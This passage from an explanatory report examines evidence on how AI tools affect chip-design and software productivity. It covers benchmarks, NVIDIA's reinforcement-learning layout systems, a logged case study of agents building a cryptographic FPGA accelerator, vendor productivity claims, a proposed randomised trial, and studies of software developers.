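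These repairs are another part of the surrounding work that depends on skill in writing RTL code. Written instructions on how to approach timing problems helped the weaker models more. GPT-5.4 fixed one more task with the instructions, while MiniMax M2.7 fixed eleven instead of seven. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

TicTacBench leaves out the choice between changing the code and changing the layout. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER-Bench*, designed a test of exactly that choice. It derives three tasks from one design:

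1. Write the code from the specification.
2. Turn correct but physically poor code into a good layout.
3. Go all the way from the specification to the layout.

The smallest proposed budget allows 40 simulations, 10 synthesis runs and 3 full layouts within four hours. If an agent does well on the first two tasks but badly on the third with the same total budget, it has trouble deciding when to go back to the code or how to use its runs.

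This comparison hasn't been run yet. The July 2026 paper reports only a pilot of ten separate tasks, and the layout of the design for the main test was still unfinished. In one pilot task, OpenAI's Codex agent raised a small processor's clock speed to 182 MHz, compared with 99 MHz for the reference solution. That is impressive for a single design, but Zhou and colleagues rightly treat the pilot as a check of the test itself rather than a ranking of agents.

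### Why layout is harder than code

Youngman and colleagues argue that geometry is hard to express as a sequence of words. A layout file can list every wire as a set of coordinates, but the entries for two wires that are too close together may be thousands of lines apart. A layout with only 1,000 shapes has 499,500 possible pairs. A rule checker can find the bad pairs quickly, so a model does better calling the checker than reading the file.

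Models that can read images avoid part of this problem. In PDAGENT-BENCH, a small model with 8 billion parameters looked at pictures of a layout and decided where to put the large blocks. With expert instructions, it matched or beat specialised placement programs on timing in a test of five designs. But positioning a few large blocks is much easier to judge from a picture than routing millions of wires. In *ICLayout-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on the layout of custom circuits, higher reasoning effort didn't consistently raise scores.

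Slow feedback is a more basic obstacle. In *A flexible language model-assisted electronic design automation framework* (Sestito, Kontou and colleagues, 2026), a language model designed a small antenna with a commercial simulator and met the target on its ninth attempt. Each simulation took about 3.4 seconds, so nine attempts took about half a minute of tool time. Nine layouts at six hours each, as in the queue example, would take more than two days.

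The results of a change are also hard to predict. If an engineer adds one storage element to the queue, the tool may move neighbouring gates to make room, and an unrelated signal may become late. Some problems appear only near the end, during routing. In OpenLayout, an encryption circuit had no rule violations until routing, when 303 appeared. The system then removed them all. On a large processor, a path that had just met its timing target was 0.43 nanoseconds late after routing.

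A repair can also improve one property of a design while making another worse. Every agent in TicTacBench made its designs worse on average, measured by area multiplied by delay. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026), a set of 145 tasks on fixing layouts and meeting targets, identifies weighing such trade-offs as the main difficulty when an agent has several targets.

### NVIDIA's gains from other kinds of AI

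The most striking productivity figure in this area comes from NVCell, an NVIDIA system that has little to do with language models. It redraws standard cells, the small ready-made layouts for logic gates and storage elements that chips largely consist of. NVIDIA has to redraw about 2,500 to 3,000 of them for each new factory process. According to Bill Dally, this used to take eight people about ten months, and NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU.

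*NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) describes the original version. One program arranges the transistors by trying many random changes and mostly keeping the improvements. Another generates possible wirings by combining parts of earlier ones. A third then fixes violations of the layout rules. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving a large reward for removing violations and a small penalty for each step.

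The method suits cells because they are small, a checker can score every attempt, and most violations involve only nearby wires. After training on one cell, the program could fix the others the team tried. NVCell produced clean layouts for over 92% of more than 1,000 simpler, single-row cells. About 15% were narrower than the existing versions and fewer than 2% were wider.

The overnight figure probably leaves out some human work. In an earlier account, NVIDIA's *Silicon Express Lanes*, Dally said NVCell cut a ten-person team's months of work to a couple of days and let engineers concentrate on a few difficult cells they had to draw by hand. Neither figure includes the effort of building the system.

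Still, 80 person-months is a large saving on one task. Spread over the two years between processes, it equals the work of just over three full-time engineers, which is small for a company of NVIDIA's size. The ten months could matter more if other teams are waiting for the cells.

NVIDIA's PrefixRL also uses reinforcement learning, to design adders and similar arithmetic circuits. It changes a circuit, has a synthesis tool measure the result and learns from the score. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) reports 64-bit adders up to 30% smaller than existing designs at the same speed, and 32-bit adders up to 16% smaller. Tom's Hardware quotes Dally calling the results "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with". These gains are in the quality of one component that takes up only part of a chip, and they don't measure engineers' time.

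Both systems show that AI can bring large gains outside code writing. They aren't evidence that a language model could do the same, because neither reads specifications or writes scripts. A language model can help such a system, however. In *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), a language model suggests which transistors to group, and NVCell draws the layout. Compared with a leading earlier method on a set of complex cells for a 2-nanometre process, this made cells up to 19.4% smaller and produced 23.5% more clean layouts.

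## What gains have been measured on chip projects?

NVIDIA redrew its cells overnight, a large gain on a single task. Evidence about whole projects is harder to find, and much of it comes from a survey, the logs of one well-documented project, and figures from companies that sell AI tools.

### Adoption in verification

Siemens reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey on AI in verification use AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The most common uses are debugging, generating tests and testbenches, and analysing coverage. Participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. Cost was not among the main barriers, which were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results.

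The barriers are consistent with the debugging experiments, in which a model's access to logs and waveforms often mattered more than the choice of model. The leading uses are all tasks other than writing design code, but this is weak evidence that design code matters less. The survey asked about verification, so writing design code was unlikely to rank high.

The survey also defined AI broadly, so its adoption figure covers very different uses. It includes both programs that use older machine learning to choose which tests to run each night and agents that plan the tests, run them and investigate the failures. The reported benefits are participants' own impressions. Engineers who feel more productive may well be right, but their answers don't show whether the gain was 5% or 50%.

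First-silicon success fell to 5% in the same survey, but this doesn't show that AI is ineffective or makes chips worse. Large chips take 18 to 36 months, so teams probably started many of the chips behind the 2026 figure before today's agents existed, whereas the AI questions concern their current work. Projects have also become harder, so the fall can't be used on its own to measure AI's effect. AI raised the success rate by two thirds if it would otherwise have been 3%, but halved it if it would otherwise have been 10%. According to Siemens, participants also reported firmware, security and power problems among the causes of respins, and a tool that writes better tests for RTL code may do little to prevent those.

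Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't help much. If adoption was the same among the 320 ASIC participants as in the whole survey, only about 55 of them weren't using AI beyond pilots. At a success rate of 5%, fewer than three of them would have had a first-silicon success. Teams with the hardest chips may also be the most eager to try AI, which would make AI look harmful even if it helped.

### One developer and 232 logs

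The logs of a single project provide much more detail. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how one developer and a group of agents based on Anthropic's Claude models built a cryptographic accelerator between January and June 2026. The accelerator runs on an FPGA, a chip mounted here on a card that plugs into a computer. It performs two standard methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, one that lets two parties agree on a secret key and one that signs messages. It also generates private keys and protects them on the chip.

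The developer usually gave the agents one to three sentences of instruction and any relevant tool output. The agents wrote the Verilog, simulated it, ran the FPGA tools, wrote software for the host computer and maintained a reference model in Python. The developer reviewed everything before it went to the simulator, the synthesis tool or the board. When the cause of a failure became clear, the agents wrote a short rule for use in later sessions. According to one rule, adding even an unused port could break the timing elsewhere on such a full chip.

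The team logged each significant piece of work as it finished, which produced 232 entries. An entry counts as a success if the work eventually met its acceptance criterion, even after several attempts and human corrections.

| Task | Entries | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 53 | 45 | 85% |
| Host software and tools | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Releases and project management | 14 | 11 | 79% |
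| Research and architecture | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Debug | 47 | 35 | 74% |
| RTL generation | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Verification | 33 | 23 | 70% |
| Review | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Synthesis and optimisation | 38 | 20 | 53% |
| Integration and bring-up | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| **Total** | **232** | **166** | **72%** |

Of the 232 entries, 7 (3%) were for RTL generation. This supports the claim that writing new design code is a small part of the job, and the evidence comes from records made during the project rather than from memory. But the share of entries doesn't measure the share of time. Of the 179 entries that recorded the number of attempts, 57% took one, while connecting the parts of the signature circuit took 14. Some debugging and optimisation also involved changing design code, so skill at writing RTL mattered in more than seven entries.

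The schedule shows a similar pattern. The team released a first version of the accelerator by about week 12 of the six months, then spent the remaining time getting the card to work, finding faults, making the circuit faster and adding the protection for private keys. Some of this later work was new design, so the schedule doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of work either.

The agents' output is another rough guide. Token records survive for the project's last six weeks, when the agents generated 21.6 million tokens. Park and colleagues estimate that the roughly 26,000 lines of code generated or modified during the whole project, at 15 tokens a line, would come to less than 2% of that. The total also includes rejected drafts of code, so the actual share spent on writing code was higher. But the agents processed about 207 times as many tokens as they generated, so most of the computing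 clearly went into reading.

### Where the agents failed

The agents succeeded less often at work that depended on the physical chip. The last two rows before the total cover fitting the design onto an FPGA that was already almost full and getting it working with real hardware. The shipped version used 98.5% of the chip's logic slices, and its tightest signal arrived only 49 picoseconds early.

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agents could observe. If a simulation gives a wrong output, the agent can read the evidence in a file. On the board, a wrong byte may come from the design, the driver, the host software or the circuit that moves data between them, and it looks the same in each case. Three faults that seemed to be in the RTL code were in the host software. In one, the host was waiting for the design to send the result of a signature check, but the design put that result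 in a status register. The team tried to repair the RTL code twice before finding the mistake.

This explanation is plausible, and AIChipBench supports it, since agents there succeeded about twice as often when they were told where the first wrong value was. But the project's own figures can't establish it. The developer could use judgement when accepting a document, but a circuit's output had to match the reference byte for byte. Part of the difference may therefore come from circuits being checked more strictly. Fitting a design onto a nearly full chip is also hard even for people who can see everything the tools report. Weaker models don't explain the pattern, because the tasks with the lowest success rates mostly used Opus 4.8, the strongest model of the main period.

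The small numbers of attempts also make most of the rows hard to rank. Five successes in seven attempts give a 95% interval of about 36% to 92% for the true success rate, so the table doesn't show whether the agents were better at writing RTL code than at debugging it. Documentation and synthesis are the only pair of rows whose intervals don't overlap.

These results depended heavily on the developer's corrections. Of the 179 entries with data on corrections, 88 needed at least one human edit. The most common edits corrected the circuit's logic or the timing of its signals within the RTL code. Unsupervised agents would therefore succeed much less often than the 72% suggests.

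### Ten confident mistakes

Park and colleagues describe ten episodes in which the agents, or the developer acting on their advice, confidently reached a wrong conclusion and later had to reverse it. In one, transfers to the card froze about one time in 20. The cause was an old command that stayed in a register after a reset, but for a long time the team treated the freezes as a driver fault. The test program recovered from each freeze automatically, which hid the problem for weeks. In a comparison of 500 runs, the repair reduced freezes from 24 to one, and a further 1,500 runs had none.

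In another episode, data was stuck on its way back to the host, and two attempted repairs emptied the wrong queue. The agents also described a failure to verify signatures as occasional, although it happened in all 200 attempts under the same conditions. They once concluded that the design had run out of logic, but a group of agents told to challenge this found that the limit was how densely the tools could pack it.

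The ten episodes in 232 entries are only the ones that somebody noticed and wrote up, so the true rate may be higher. The logs also don't record how many hours each one wasted, and one long detour can lose more time than many small successes save. Having other agents look for flaws in a diagnosis before anyone acts on it takes little time by comparison, but it works only if they don't share the original mistake.

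### A bug that passed the standard tests

The project's most serious bug was in the signature circuit. To sign a message, the circuit generates a candidate signature and checks that none of its numbers is too large. If one is, the circuit tries again with a new candidate. Reading a number from memory took two clock cycles, and the check ended before the last one or two numbers arrived. This usually made no difference, but for one message, the only oversized number in the fifth candidate was the last to be read. The circuit accepted that candidate when it should have continued to the eighth, producing an invalid signature.

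The circuit had passed all its known-answer tests, the usual tests for such hardware, which compare the outputs for fixed inputs with known correct ones. None of those inputs led to a candidate with an error in exactly that place. A long random test of about 84,000 checks had also passed, and the agents had reported no failures. A later random test found the bug. The team then misdiagnosed it twice before establishing that the same message always triggered it.

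The repair let the check run for one or two more cycles. An eight-hour test then made 779,945 checks, 301,343 of them on newly signed messages, and none failed. If the newly signed messages were independent and typical of real use, the test would probably have exposed any remaining fault that affected more than about one signature in 100,000.

A human designer could have introduced the same bug, and the standard tests would have missed it too. Park and colleagues therefore argue that code should be accepted based on its tests, not on who wrote it. The project delivered a working product this way even though more than a quarter of the logged tasks failed, which shows how better verification can make an unreliable code generator useful. An ASIC team would have had less freedom to revise the design. This project repaired the signature check in build 84 and shipped build 89, but if the bug had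 reached a manufactured chip, correcting it could have required a respin.

One person and a group of agents completed the project in about six months, but nobody built the same accelerator without AI, so the productivity gain is unknown. The project used one family of models and one developer, who is also the paper's first author. Three of the other four authors work for the company whose card carries the accelerator. The people and agents being assessed wrote the logs, and nobody outside the project checked them. A developer who knew less about cryptography or FPGAs might have accepted more of the wrong diagnoses.

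### What the toolmakers claim

Companies that sell chip-design tools publish much larger and simpler numbers. *New Synopsys.ai Copilots Deliver 2–5× Faster Chip Design Productivity* (Thiruvengadam, 2026) bases the figure in its title on "initial feedback" from users. It also gives separate figures for assistants that answer questions, write scripts, generate RTL code and prepare formal verification.

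Synopsys's newer products are agents that carry out long sequences of tasks. In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated an agent that plans tests, runs them, investigates failures and improves coverage. The company said the agent reached validated RTL code up to 50 times faster. A day later, Synopsys (2026) reported that a debugging workflow developed with Microsoft shortened the debug cycle by 25–40% in early evaluations. AMD was evaluating Synopsys's workflows at the time.

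In September Synopsys brought its agents together under the name AgentEngineer. Its announcement, *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents* (Design & Reuse), reports that "market leaders" achieved up to 50 times faster verification and a 30% rise in productivity. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that general availability was due by the end of the year.

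Cadence launched a competing product, ChipStack, in February 2026, claiming up to tenfold productivity. Siemens has made the broadest claim, telling reporters in Seoul in August that AI can cut design time by as much as a factor of ten, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*.

| Product and task | Claimed gain | Baseline given with the figure | Who measured |
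|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys assistants, chip design in general | 2–5 times | None | Users' initial feedback |
| Synopsys assistant, answering questions | Up to 70% faster | None | Not stated |
| Synopsys assistant, writing scripts | Up to 60% faster; 20 times in specific cases | None | Not stated |
| Synopsys assistant, generating RTL code | Up to 30% | None | Initial customers |
| Synopsys assistant, formal verification | 4–5 times | None | Initial customers |
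| Synopsys debugging workflow | 25–40% shorter cycle | None | Early evaluations |
| Synopsys verification agent, July | Up to 50 times | "Traditional" workflows without the product | Synopsys demonstration |
| AgentEngineer, verification, September | Up to 50 times | None | Unnamed customers |
| ChipStack, design code, tests and debug | Up to 10 times | None | Cadence |
| ChipStack at Altera, verification | About 10 times "in some areas" | None | Altera |
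| ChipStack at Tenstorrent, formal verification | Up to 4 times | None | Tenstorrent |
| Siemens, chip design in general | Up to 10 times | None | Siemens |

The result from Tenstorrent, a processor design company, is among the more informative because it comes from an evaluation. Daniel Cummings, an engineer there, said in Cadence's announcement that ChipStack cut verification time by up to four times on three important blocks over three months. He didn't say how long the blocks would have taken without ChipStack, or how Tenstorrent estimated that. Since four times was the maximum, the other two blocks probably gained less. If, for example, all three would have taken the same time without ChipStack and the gains were 4, 2 and 1.5 times, the overall gain would be 2.1 times, which is still very good.

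The other customers Cadence quoted gave less detail. An Altera director reported a tenfold reduction in verification effort in some areas but did not say which. Qualcomm described its early results as encouraging but gave no figure. Cadence is unlikely to quote disappointed customers in a product announcement, so even accurate quotations give too favourable a picture of the typical result.

### Reading an "up to" figure

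Even an accurate maximum can be a poor guide to the gain across a whole project. Suppose a company has ten blocks that each need 100 hours of verification. An agent finishes one of them 50 times faster, in two hours, and reduces the time for each of the other nine by 20%. The company can truthfully report a gain of up to 50 times, but total verification time falls only from 1,000 hours to 722, an overall gain of about 1.4 times.

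The units also matter, because Synopsys compares weeks of manual labour with hours of work by the agent. Four weeks of labour is 160 working hours, and a fiftieth of that is just over three hours. If an engineer then spends two days reviewing the agent's tests, the job takes about 19 hours and the gain falls to about eight times. That is still a large saving, but review would take up most of the remaining time.

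Gains on different tasks also shouldn't be multiplied together. Imagine an engineer who spends two hours a week looking for answers, three writing scripts and five preparing formal verification. If AI cuts these times by 70%, 60% and 80%, the engineer saves 7.2 hours of a 40-hour week and does the whole week's work 1.2 times as fast. Multiplying the three speed-ups would give a factor of about 42. Wang adds that the announcements differ in their tasks, baselines and standards for accepting a result, so they can't be compared directly either. A company that reports a tenfold gain may have chosen an easier task than a company that reports a twofold gain.

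Even so, the claims give some indication of where the gains are. Among the gains Synopsys reports for its assistants, the 30% for generating RTL code is the smallest. If coding made up half of design work, it took about 12.75 of every 100 hours on the average ASIC team in the 2022 survey. A 30% rise in coding productivity would save 2.9 hours per 100, while cutting verification engineers' debugging time by 25–40% would save between 5.9 and 9.4.

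If the 30% applied to all design work, not just coding, it would save 5.9 hours, the same as the lowest debugging figure. So the comparison favours the surrounding work, though not by a wide margin. It also relies on early results from different customers, and a shorter debug cycle doesn't always mean less labour.

### A trial that would settle the question

A direct test would have to vary AI's help with design code separately from its help with everything else. A chip company could take a stream of similar design changes and assign each one at random to one of four groups:

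1. Engineers work without AI.
2. AI writes the design code, and engineers do the surrounding work.
3. Engineers write the design code, and AI helps with the surrounding work.
4. AI helps with both.

In the second group, an agent could compile its code and run the existing tests, as modern coding agents normally do, but engineers would write any new tests, trace the failures and read the timing reports. Without a clear rule like this, the agent would do much of the surrounding work, and the second and fourth groups would be nearly the same.

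The main measure should be the time to an accepted change, reported with working hours and costs. Wang suggests writing an "acceptance contract" beforehand that lists the required checks, the assumptions, the physical limits and who may approve a change. Correcting a faulty test creates a new version of the contract that needs its own approval. After acceptance, a separate team would look for remaining faults with tests that neither the engineers nor the agents had seen.

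Assigning individual changes at random has two drawbacks. If agents produce so many changes that reviewers fall behind, changes in all four groups will wait longer, and a comparison between the groups will miss that delay. Engineers may also take what they learn from an AI tool on one change and use it on the next, even when they are supposed to make that one without AI. The company could avoid both problems by randomising whole teams, or by giving teams the tools in a random order. But it would then have far fewer units to compare, and the teams might differ a lot to begin with.

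Smaller effects need larger trials to detect. Suppose the times for comparable changes vary so much that about two thirds fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in speed, the trial would need about 33 changes in each group. It would need about 800 in each group to detect a 15% gain, which is what instant coding would bring to a typical team, and nearly 8,000 to distinguish a 15% gain from a 10% gain. A company could therefore check the toolmakers' boldest claims with a fairly small trial. Finding out whether code or the surrounding work matters more could take a very large one if the two effects are close, though the answer would then matter less to the company.

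Respins would be a poor outcome measure for such a trial. Detecting even a doubling of first-silicon success, from 5% to 10%, would require about 430 chips in each of two groups, and a leading-edge chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trial could reasonably count the faults that the hidden tests find after a change is accepted instead. FPGA projects would help too, because teams could run accepted changes on real hardware within days.

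A company that doesn't want to restrict its engineers for a whole trial could start by keeping better logs. The 232 entries from the accelerator project would have been much more informative if each had included the hours the developer spent on the task. If the developer had also done a random fifth of the tasks without AI, the logs would have contained a comparison group. Siemens likewise recommends that managers measure outcomes such as the time to find a root cause and regression efficiency.

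The full trial could show that the case against code generation is wrong. If the second group got its changes accepted almost as quickly as the fourth, without more hidden faults, AI's help with design code would account for nearly all the gain. If the third group came closer to the fourth than the second did, the surrounding work would matter more. Each kind of help may also do little alone, because faster coding only lengthens the queue for testing and faster testing leaves engineers waiting for code. In that case, the question of which matters more would have no useful answer, and a company would do best to buy both.

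## What do studies of software engineers add?

Controlled trials are scarce in chip design, but researchers have run several with software developers and followed whole software companies for months or years. Writing a program with an agent's help is much like writing RTL code with one, so these studies are a useful substitute.

### Slower while feeling faster

In 2023, Peng and colleagues published an experiment with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Programmers had to write a small web server in JavaScript, and Copilot raised their productivity by 55.8%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Writing a small program from scratch is about the easiest case for a code generator, because there is no existing code to understand.

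Three field experiments tested Copilot on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase had little or no measurable gain.

A trial in early 2025 gave a very different result. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, according to Language Log's *The effect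 of AI tools on coding*. The developers still believed that AI had sped them up.

The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. The gap between impressions and measurements still matters for chip design, because much of the evidence there consists of impressions, such as the benefits participants named in the Siemens survey or the "initial feedback" behind Synopsys's figures. The trial suggests that such impressions can be wrong even about whether a tool saves time.

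### A trial that developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

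One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that each take two hours by hand and 10% less with AI. A trial of only those eight would find a 10% saving, but across all ten tasks AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. The 67% figure may overstate the gain, because the developer might never have done the 20-hour tasks without AI.

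*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the trial and finds speed-ups between 5% and 25%, depending on the context. The author deliberately chose values that lean high for some of the estimates.

A chip company that ran a similar trial today could meet the same resistance. It could avoid part of the problem by assigning the design changes itself instead of letting engineers volunteer them.

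### Records from whole companies

Company records include the enthusiasts whom METR's trial missed, but employees largely choose how much AI to use, so keen users may differ from the rest in other ways. The usual measure is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging.

The most detailed study of this kind is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

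The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the main estimate, each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so it could have come from better models, automatic reviewers or something unrelated. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then rose further as they used it more.

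The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods give an average effect of adoption of only 14% to 18%, and the higher estimate could be due to chance. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

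Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied agents at Microsoft between January and April 2026. They estimated what adopters would have done without the agents from the output of engineers who never adopted them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over the four months. Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is what agents added to those tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents.

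| Study | Period | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first trial | February to June 2025 | Random, by task | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR, returning developers | From August 2025 | Random, by task | Tasks took 18% less time |
| METR, new developers | From August 2025 | Random, by task | Tasks took 4% less time |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | Before and after adoption | About 1.5 times as many pull requests |
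| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January to April 2026 | Adopters and non-adopters | 24% more merged pull requests |

The age of the code may explain part of the disagreement. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be chance. METR's first trial took place on mature projects. Chip companies also reuse a lot of old design code, so their gains might be closer to the lower figure. However, the AIChipBench agents did better at adapting old designs than at building new ones, though they had precise tests that many old software projects lack.

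### More than typing

Atlassian, which sells tools for software teams, found in 2025 that software developers spend 16% of their time writing code. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that time would make them 1.19 times as productive, yet He and colleagues estimate a factor of about 1.5. Developers at the company they studied may spend more of their time coding, and pull requests don't measure everything developers do. But part of the difference probably arises because agents also speed up other work, such as reading old code and tracing faults.

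The same comparison casts doubt on what developers say about their savings. In Atlassian's 2025 survey, 68% said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. If coding takes 16% of a 40-hour week, that is only 6.4 hours, so these developers must have saved a lot of time on other work, spent far longer on coding before they had AI, or overestimated. A year later, the share reporting savings of ten hours or more had dropped to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Tools improved over that year, so the true savings probably did not collapse. Developers may have started comparing their week with the previous year's AI-assisted work instead of work by hand, or noticed how long they spend correcting the output.

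The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of time saved. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites Google's chief executive as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. That percentage doesn't account for the time engineers spend approving the code.

### What happens after the code is written

At the company with the doubling target, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%.

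These percentages understate the growth in pull requests without human review because the total also rose. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, each 100 had grown to about 310, and roughly 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as before.

So far, He and colleagues haven't found that this damaged the code. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear, and the lack of review would matter most for those.

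*Vibe Coding* reports more worrying figures from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Among 22,000 developers, individual gains from AI persisted in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Bugs per developer can rise simply because each developer produces more code, but the rise in incidents per pull request means that the average change had become riskier. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the findings of He and colleagues, who chose one company with unusually favourable conditions, because Faros covers many companies.

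Data from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, are consistent with this. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarises DORA's 2025 report, in which over 80% of developers felt more productive, and AI increased both how much software teams delivered and how unstable their deliveries were. In a 2026 talk, *AI is an Amplifier*, DORA's Nathen Harvey names code review among the bottlenecks. DORA's May 2026 report describes productivity falling for the first one to three months before it rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). A chip company that tested an agent for only six weeks might therefore reject a tool that would have helped.

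Some of the problems have eased during 2026. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, analysed 22 million of these runs from August. In *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), it reports that runs finish faster and teams repair broken code sooner than at the start of the year, but most teams still weren't delivering faster. Activity on unfinished features had grown by 40% since the first quarter, so much of the extra code was apparently waiting for someone to review it and combine it with the rest.

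### Scientists and untested ideas

A similar backlog has appeared in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and the UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into research. But nearly half of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that some of the saved time goes into checking the AI's output.

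The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. The backlog is more informative than the hours, because people can probably notice untested ideas piling up more easily than they can guess how long a task would have taken without AI. A longer list of ideas isn't necessarily a problem if it lets a laboratory choose better experiments.

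*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will speed up different fields at different rates, depending on how far they can automate checking. Theoretical computer science has moved quickly because a program can check a proof. Laboratory work is slower to benefit, as Hall (2026) also reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Chip design resembles both, because a program can check a proof about the small queue in seconds, but an engineer who wants to know how the finished chip behaves has to wait for the factory to make it.

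### Half a million lines in 11 days

The clearest evidence of how far code generation can go comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language, into Rust, another language. The Rust version passed all of its tests after 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but the code is public and people use it.

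Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. When Sumner noticed a recurring error, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, and none of it worked yet. Correcting about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Agents spent most of the remaining time getting the tests to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. So even here, writing the code took less than a fifth of the calendar time. But the same models did most of the debugging and reviewing, which supports the view that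 a good coding agent can do much of the surrounding work.

The project depended on work people had already done. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun's tests made more than a million checks. Because the tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, they worked on both versions without changes. Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. A team that builds something new has neither an old version to copy nor a finished set of tests.

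The tests still missed 19 known faults, which the Bun team later fixed. In one, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of released programs, so the file was added in test versions but not in released ones. Chip engineers face a similar problem, since some Verilog constructs affect a simulation but not the circuit that the synthesis tool builds.

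### How much carries over to chips?

Agents for software have learnt from far more public code than agents for chip design. In March 2026, Zalcberg counted fewer than 7,000 public repositories tagged as Verilog or SystemVerilog on GitHub, which hosts 518 million repositories in total. The comparison exaggerates the gap because many repositories with such code aren't tagged, but the gap is still large. It seems to matter less for RTL code than it used to, now that agents can write designs of many thousands of lines. It may matter more for commercial layout tools, because models still often get their commands wrong.

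Slow feedback is probably a bigger obstacle. Bun's agents went through 135 rounds of automated testing in about a week. A chip team running one regression a night would need four and a half months to complete that many. Agents can run smaller tests on single blocks in the meantime, and a company can pay for more simulators, but some faults appear only when the whole chip runs.

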